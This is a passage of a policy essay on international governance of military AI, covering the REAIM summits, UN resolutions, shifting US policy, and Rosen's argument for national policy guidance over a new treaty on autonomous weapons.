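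Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu were less impressed with the summit document. Their paper *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), written for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, compares it with the five core recommendations of a global commission that the Dutch government had set up. The document reflects only two of them, on anchoring military AI in law and ethics and on national policies that guarantee human responsibility. Governments left out a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a network of experts.

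No government has officially explained its refusal, so accounts of the fall in support are partly guesswork. *Artificial Urgency* links the absence of the major powers to the more specific text. Delegates told Reuters that strained relations between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", wanting responsible limits but afraid of restricting themselves while adversaries did not. Payne had raised a similar problem two years earlier.

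Harjani and Liu reject the idea that a parallel UN process drew support away from the REAIM summits, because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored both. But other governments could still prefer one forum, and Afina found that many preferred the UN.

### Military AI at the General Assembly

After the Seoul summit, the Netherlands and South Korea took the subject to the General Assembly. In December 2024, the Assembly adopted Resolution 79/239, which put military AI on its agenda, and asked the Secretary-General to collect views and report on them. A large majority, including the United States, supported the resolution. In his 2025 report, the Secretary-General recommended a dedicated process open to all states.

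The sponsors then proposed what became Resolution 80/58, which called for three days of informal discussion in Geneva. The First Committee approved it on 6 November 2025 by 166 votes to five, with five abstentions (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The United States voted no this time, alongside Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. Its delegates said the resolution risked "creating a global governance regime" that would put a critical technology under central control.

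The resolution created no such regime, but American officials had some reason to expect further steps. According to the Just Security preview, the meeting appeared to be preparing the way for a formal working group.

The discussions took place from 15 to 17 June 2026, and the United States did not attend. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that participants spent much of the time on AI targeting and decision support systems, such as the Maven Smart System, which US forces had used to help identify targets in Iran earlier that year. Rosen had complained in 2024 that such systems received too little attention, but in this forum at least they were now a central subject.

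Participants did not agree on what to do about them. The measures they considered ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges, and Russia firmly opposed anything binding. Most thought further consultations would be useful, and South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested that states prepare possible next steps for the Assembly's autumn session.

A working group on military AI may have to compete with the autonomous weapons talks. The Just Security preview, written in February, predicted loud calls for a treaty through the General Assembly if the Geneva experts did not receive a full negotiating mandate. It said states would then be unlikely to accept another formal process on military AI in general. At their Review Conference in November 2026, the CCW's parties agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument, which fell short of a negotiating mandate.

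### What Rosen expected from Trump

Rosen published *The AI Presidency* in Just Security in December 2024, a month before Trump returned to office. She wrote that change under him "may be more evolutionary than revolutionary". Most of her reasons were domestic. Federal agencies had built up rules and routines on AI that no president could easily dismantle, many with support from both parties. During Trump's first term, his administration had also issued two executive orders on AI, and the Pentagon had adopted its ethical principles for AI. She expected him to loosen regulation and rely more on existing law, but not to abandon these frameworks.

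Rosen was more guarded about diplomacy, saying that international efforts faced "an uncertain future" and that "America First" might become "America Alone". She suggested that Europe might have to take over leadership of AI governance, though it has far less influence than the United States.

In less than two years, the United States went from leading diplomacy on military AI to voting against a UN resolution it had previously supported, withholding its endorsement in A Coruña and staying away from the June talks. The Political Declaration's members had held a plenary meeting and set up working groups, which Rosen had cited as progress, but according to the Just Security preview, this work ended with the change of administration in 2025.

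If Rosen's "evolutionary" forecast applied to international policy, it was wrong, and the warning about "America Alone" has held up much better. Her argument about bureaucratic inertia was stronger for domestic rules, which officials can go on applying without new orders from the White House. The declaration's meetings depended on the American government, so a new administration could end them by losing interest.

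The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 allows "any lawful use" of AI, which fits Rosen's expectation that the administration would rely on existing law. But the strategy is a sharper break with earlier policy than she had expected, since it mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism".

Rosen became more pessimistic soon after Trump took office. She had called the Paris AI summit of February 2025 a "litmus test" of whether his administration would cooperate with China to a limited extent. The United States refused to support the summit's declaration, which China supported. She said afterwards on the Just Security podcast that colleagues felt there was no longer any appetite for a truly inclusive global framework, and she worried that this was an omen.

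The end of the working groups also meant that no government was left to carry out Rosen's proposals for the Political Declaration. The Just Security preview suggested that REAIM could take over the practical work, and Europe has partly filled the role Rosen foresaw for it, supplying most of the endorsements in A Coruña. But the summit ended with no sign of whether there would be another or who would host it.

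## Rosen's case for policy guidance over a new treaty

Rosen put her hopes in the Political Declaration partly because she thought a treaty unlikely. She also doubts that law alone can govern military AI. In August 2024 she argued that existing law already binds states that use AI, but that it does not cover every important use and outsiders can rarely prove that AI contributed to a breach. She concluded that policy guidance, codes of conduct and rules of engagement (a military's orders on when its troops may use force) can do more in the near term.

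### What existing law covers

The United States, Britain and Russia have repeatedly said that IHL is sufficient to regulate autonomous weapons, and Rosen calls this view "largely correct". She regards AI as a tool that does not change a state's obligations. For example, a commander still may not attack civilians if a program recommends it. If armed forces obey the law when they use AI, the existing rules should in theory protect people well enough.

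Later in the same article, though, she calls the belief that existing law is sufficient part of the "most pernicious myth" about military AI. The two statements are compatible because the first is about autonomous weapons and the second about every military use of AI. Many AI systems have no direct connection to killing, even if they increase its pace or scale. An agency that uses AI to sort intercepted phone calls is not carrying out an attack, and Rosen thinks IHL is the wrong body of law for such work. She adds that states don't agree on how the law applies to AI even where it clearly applies.

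Rosen describes Article 36 reviews, one of her examples, as a duty of "states", but only parties to Additional Protocol I have that duty, and the United States, Israel and India have not joined. The Pentagon reviews new weapons under its own policy. The correction helps her argument, because legal review already depends on national policy in some of the countries furthest ahead with military AI.

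Rosen wants IHRL to govern outside armed conflict. In her October 2023 Just Security article, she also asked states to reaffirm that it applies during armed conflict, while conceding that lawyers dispute how it then interacts with IHL. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for the June talks in Geneva, shows why applying IHRL matters for software. Under the right to privacy, a state may collect personal data only if doing so is necessary, proportionate and for a specific legitimate aim. Human Rights Watch argues that armed forces must not use data repurposed outside that aim. This rule applies at the intelligence stage, where IHL is least useful.

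Rosen relies on human rights law to fill the gap. But the United States, the government whose practice she knows best, has long denied that its main human rights treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, applies to what it does abroad.

She also cites a General Assembly resolution of March 2024, which called on states to stop using AI systems that they cannot operate in compliance with IHRL. Rosen notes that the resolution is not binding and does not explicitly address military and intelligence uses. In fact, the preamble limits the resolution to AI "in the non-military domain", so it gives no direct support for applying human rights law to an army's AI. It might still cover a civilian intelligence agency, although the text does not mention one.

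### The problem of proof

People on the ground can usually tell that a drone has struck. But Rosen says it is "virtually impossible" for them to tell whether AI was involved, because AI need not change a weapon's physical signature and many systems can switch between using it and not using it. An investigator may establish that a strike killed civilians and still not know whether software contributed to the mistake. Governments could also cheat on an AI agreement far more easily than on a conventional arms control treaty.

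"Virtually impossible" is too strong. Rosen herself pointed out on the Carnegie Council podcast that Israel's armed forces have said they use AI to speed up targeting. US commanders have talked publicly about using it against Iran. Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that they spent about 20 seconds on each person flagged as a suspected militant by a program called Lavender, and often checked only that the target was male.

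However, these disclosures came from governments or insiders and describe general practice, and they seldom establish whether AI caused a particular death. One exception is a Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. According to *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026), the drones were beyond their operators' control and used AI to look for fuel canisters near a petrol station. One miscalculated its path and killed three people running for shelter. In that case the AI was in the weapon itself, but a program that draws up a target list leaves no wreckage to examine.

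Rosen is right that proof is hard, but this is a poor reason to prefer policy to law. Any rule specifically about AI, including a voluntary one, has the same problem, and a government that breaks a voluntary rule does not risk a legal claim. Rules that never mention AI are easier to apply. For example, a deliberate attack on civilians is unlawful whatever software the attacker used, though a court may need the software's records to decide who was responsible.

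Rosen's argument is stronger for the rules a government imposes on its own forces. A commander can read a system's logs, and a military lawyer can ask an analyst why they accepted a target, so neither needs outside inspectors. Rosen does not make this point, but it is a good reason to expect results from rules of engagement. It gives less reason to expect them from the Political Declaration, because its members can learn no more about one another's systems than the parties to a treaty could.

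### An example: one strike under six sets of rules

The following hypothetical case is not Rosen's. A civilian intelligence agency's software scans phone records and aerial images and proposes a man as a target. A military officer reads the file and approves a strike. A drone flies to the place the officer chose and hits it, using AI only to steer. The state has endorsed the Political Declaration and the Seoul Blueprint and is a party to Additional Protocol I.

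| Rules | Software proposes the target | Officer approves it | Drone strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty on autonomous weapons, as supporters propose it | No | No | No, because a person chose the target |
| Political Declaration (not binding) | No, because the agency is civilian | Yes, since the officer relies on AI | Yes, for the drone's AI |
| Seoul Blueprint (not binding) | Probably, since it covers AI in intelligence operations | Yes | Yes, for the drone's AI |
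| Article 36 | Disputed, since the software is not a weapon | No, since it concerns equipment and methods, not single decisions | Yes, before the drone enters service |
| IHL | Indirectly, through the duty to verify targets | Yes, in armed conflict | Yes, in armed conflict |
| IHRL | Yes, especially on privacy | Yes, most strictly outside armed conflict | Yes, most strictly outside armed conflict |

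The treaty does not cover any of the three steps because of how its supporters define the weapons. Under the ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a weapon is not autonomous merely because it navigates by itself or locks on to a target that a person has already defined. The paper excludes decision-support systems. In November 2026, the CCW's parties agreed to elaborate an instrument that would probably not cover this strike either, since it concerns only lethal autonomous weapons.

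The treaty would apply if the facts were slightly different. Suppose the officer sends the drone to patrol a district for six hours and attack any vehicle that fits a profile. The drone selects the target, and the officer cannot know in advance what it will hit or when. The ICRC would allow such a weapon only against certain kinds of target and only where no civilians are present. If the profile described people instead of vehicles, the ICRC would ban the weapon outright.

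IHL regulates the first step more than Rosen's argument suggests. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, and the ICRC expects them to use information from all sources reasonably available to them. An officer who approves the file without asking how the software chose the man may therefore break the law even if the drone works perfectly. The duty binds the state as a party to the conflict, so civilian agency staff who help plan the strike are not exempt. Human Rights Watch says a military can't use lack of time as an excuse if its own choice to use AI caused the time pressure.

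If there is no armed conflict, IHL does not apply. IHRL would then generally allow the state to kill the man only as a last resort against an imminent threat to life, so a strike planned from a file would almost certainly be unlawful.

The example supports Rosen's complaint that the debate on autonomous weapons overlooks much of what matters, since the software determined whose file reached the officer. It is a weaker argument against a treaty, because a treaty's supporters do not propose it as a remedy for target lists. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty on autonomous weapons and, separately, wants governments to stop basing targeting decisions on AI until they have safeguards in place.

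### Rosen's practical measures

After the Seoul summit, Rosen listed steps that governments could take without waiting for a treaty or a global consensus. In her Carnegie Council article, she asks them to publish their national strategies, policies and laws on military AI. She also asks them to declassify, with redactions, their procedures for decisions on the use of force and for the intelligence work that supports combat.

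She also wants governments to compile case studies of responsible use and share them with competitors as well as allies. Legal reviews are usually classified, but she suggested on the Just Security podcast that governments redact them and pass them to NATO and Five Eyes partners. Tess Bridgeman, a former legal adviser at the National Security Council who spoke on Rosen's panel, argued that cooperating serves armed forces' own interests, because transparency builds trust in a system and people adopt trusted systems more quickly.

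Her most ambitious proposal is for lawyers to work out how the law applies to one use of AI at a time, as the Oxford Process did for cyberspace. The process began in 2020 at ELAC, the Oxford institute where Rosen has worked. International lawyers issued short statements of what the law requires on specific problems, such as cyberattacks on hospitals and election interference. For AI, they might decide how much checking an officer must do before relying on a target that software has proposed.

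The Oxford statements have authority because many respected lawyers signed them, but those lawyers did not speak for governments. Rosen wants lawyers from rival states to take part, which would give the results more authority but make agreement harder to reach. For the SIPRI study *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard and Goussac (2025) interviewed officials from every UN regional group about such options. Some valued legal guidance because it clarifies obligations without creating new ones. Others said it has little influence outside legal circles, or worried that it would reflect only the practice of richer countries.

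Most of these steps require governments to be open about sensitive tools, which Rosen expects them to resist. Redaction eases the problem, since a government can publish the rules for using a tool without describing the tool. Publication can still be slow. The Obama administration adopted its guidance on drone strikes in 2013 and released a redacted version in 2016, after the American Civil Liberties Union sued for it.

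Her 2023 Just Security article gives more detail on what good guidance might contain. She proposes that two authorised people take part in every operation with an AI-enabled drone, a rule borrowed from the handling of nuclear weapons. She would allow no more than seconds or minutes between a person's approval of a target and the strike, and would bar drones from hunting on their own for people on a pre-approved list. She also wants regular audits of the AI, with the results sent to members of Congress and a redacted version released to the public. A president or defence secretary could order most of this in a day, while diplomats would struggle to agree on so much detail.

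### Policy that governments can revoke

A president can cancel a predecessor's policy guidance. Rosen acknowledged this weakness in the same article, writing that such guidance is "not a substitute" for the protection that law gives. Her example was President Biden's memorandum on drone strikes and special operations raids, which was meant to protect civilians better than the laws of war do. It was not legally binding, the government could suspend it in secret at any time, and it contained many exemptions for self-defence. It also covered only a fraction of US drone strikes, leaving out those in places the government classed as areas of active hostilities, notably Iraq and Syria.

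Less than a year later, in her Carnegie Council article, she drew a more favourable lesson from the same history. She wrote that experience with drones suggests non-binding instruments "may be more effective in practice" at keeping ethical guardrails in place. She gives no evidence for the comparison in the article, but it has some merit. Obama's guidance required near certainty that a strike would harm no civilians, a much stricter test than IHL sets or any new treaty was likely to impose.

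However, Donald Trump replaced that guidance with looser rules in 2017, and Biden's memorandum tightened them again in 2022. International law did not prevent either change. The Political Declaration has been just as fragile, since its working groups stopped meeting after the administration changed in 2025. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's limits that February as a sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. If so, Rosen's approach will achieve least in the United States, where she most wanted it to start.

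States can also leave treaties. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced that they were leaving the ban on anti-personnel landmines, citing security. But a government leaving the ban has to announce its withdrawal, give reasons and wait six months, or longer if it is at war. This gives other states and its own voters time to object, which they don't have when a government secretly suspends a policy.

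### The case for binding rules

Like Rosen, the ICRC's lawyers find that existing law already imposes strict limits and that states disagree about what those limits are. They conclude that states should write the limits down. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues that IHL "does not provide all the answers" and that governments urgently need new binding rules. Its version of the two-tier approach would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. The ICRC considers legal reviews essential, but each state conducts its own, so they can't replace limits that states have agreed together.

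Companies may have reasons to want such limits too. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* reports that when the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president appealed for a treaty in August 2026, they noted that even arms manufacturers had asked for more legal clarity. The shared interpretations Rosen proposes would provide some of that clarity, but a manufacturer that sells to many countries would probably still prefer a single treaty to separate national policies.

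The ICRC's favourite precedent is the CCW protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted in 1995 before anyone had used the weapons widely. The protocol has no inspectors, so its success is evidence that a ban can work without strong verification. It is a less convincing precedent for autonomous weapons, because the ICRC attributes full compliance partly to armies not having fielded such lasers yet, and it says that autonomous weapons "are already a reality". The comparison is stronger for autonomous weapons that target people, because the ICRC says armed forces still typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and ships.

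Human Rights Watch objects to the non-binding Political Declaration and REAIM documents themselves, saying that their vague language of "responsibility" may obscure duties that states already have under international law. A government that promises to be "responsible" can seem to be volunteering for something already legally required. Rosen dislikes the word for similar reasons, and the briefing cites her Carnegie Council article on the gap between principles and practice. But she would strengthen the declaration, while Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on AI-based targeting.

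The moratorium has little chance while the United States and Israel rely on such systems in war. Much of the rest of the organisation's programme resembles Rosen's, including common good practices for testing, legal review and auditing. The main difference is that the organisation also asks for ways for victims to obtain redress, which policy guidance seldom provides. If an officer breaks an internal rule, his superiors may discipline him, but the family of a person he wrongly killed normally has no claim under that rule.

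### A treaty or policy, or both

Blanchard and Goussac call the choice between a treaty and no treaty a false one. The officials they interviewed were weighing questions such as how much a rule would change behaviour, whether the main military powers would accept it and whether a modest step would lead to a bigger one. Many expected a treaty to have the most effect but doubted that it could win broad support. A political declaration is easier to agree on but often vague, and several people warned that governments sometimes treat one as the end of the process. Because no single measure can deal with every concern, Blanchard and Goussac advise states to pursue declarations and legal guidance while continuing to develop an instrument in Geneva.

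In a later opinion piece, *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Blanchard argues that non-binding agreements can influence behaviour and prepare the ground for law. Rosen could accept both points. Her measures would even help treaty drafters, since agreed interpretations could supply wording and case studies could show where the limits should lie. But her phrasing presents policy and law as alternatives, as when she writes that the future of military AI governance depends on policy efforts "rather than legal regulation".

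Elsewhere she is more careful, saying that the solution "may lie more at the level of policy than law" and calling her approach the "most viable path" in the current geopolitical climate. She does not claim in either statement that policy can fully replace law, so her 2023 warning does not contradict them. She would answer the ICRC that guidance a government might revoke is still better than a treaty that the states it mainly targets will not sign. That answer is reasonable as long as governments are willing to issue the guidance.

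She has another reply to the problem of secret suspension, though she has not developed it. On the Carnegie Council podcast in March 2024, she said the United States must develop domestic "legal frameworks" as well as policies, and then persuade other countries to follow. Congress could put rules such as the two-person requirement into a statute, which a president could not lawfully set aside by memorandum. The statute would bind only the United States, but it could cover the CIA as well as the Pentagon and would not need Russia's consent.
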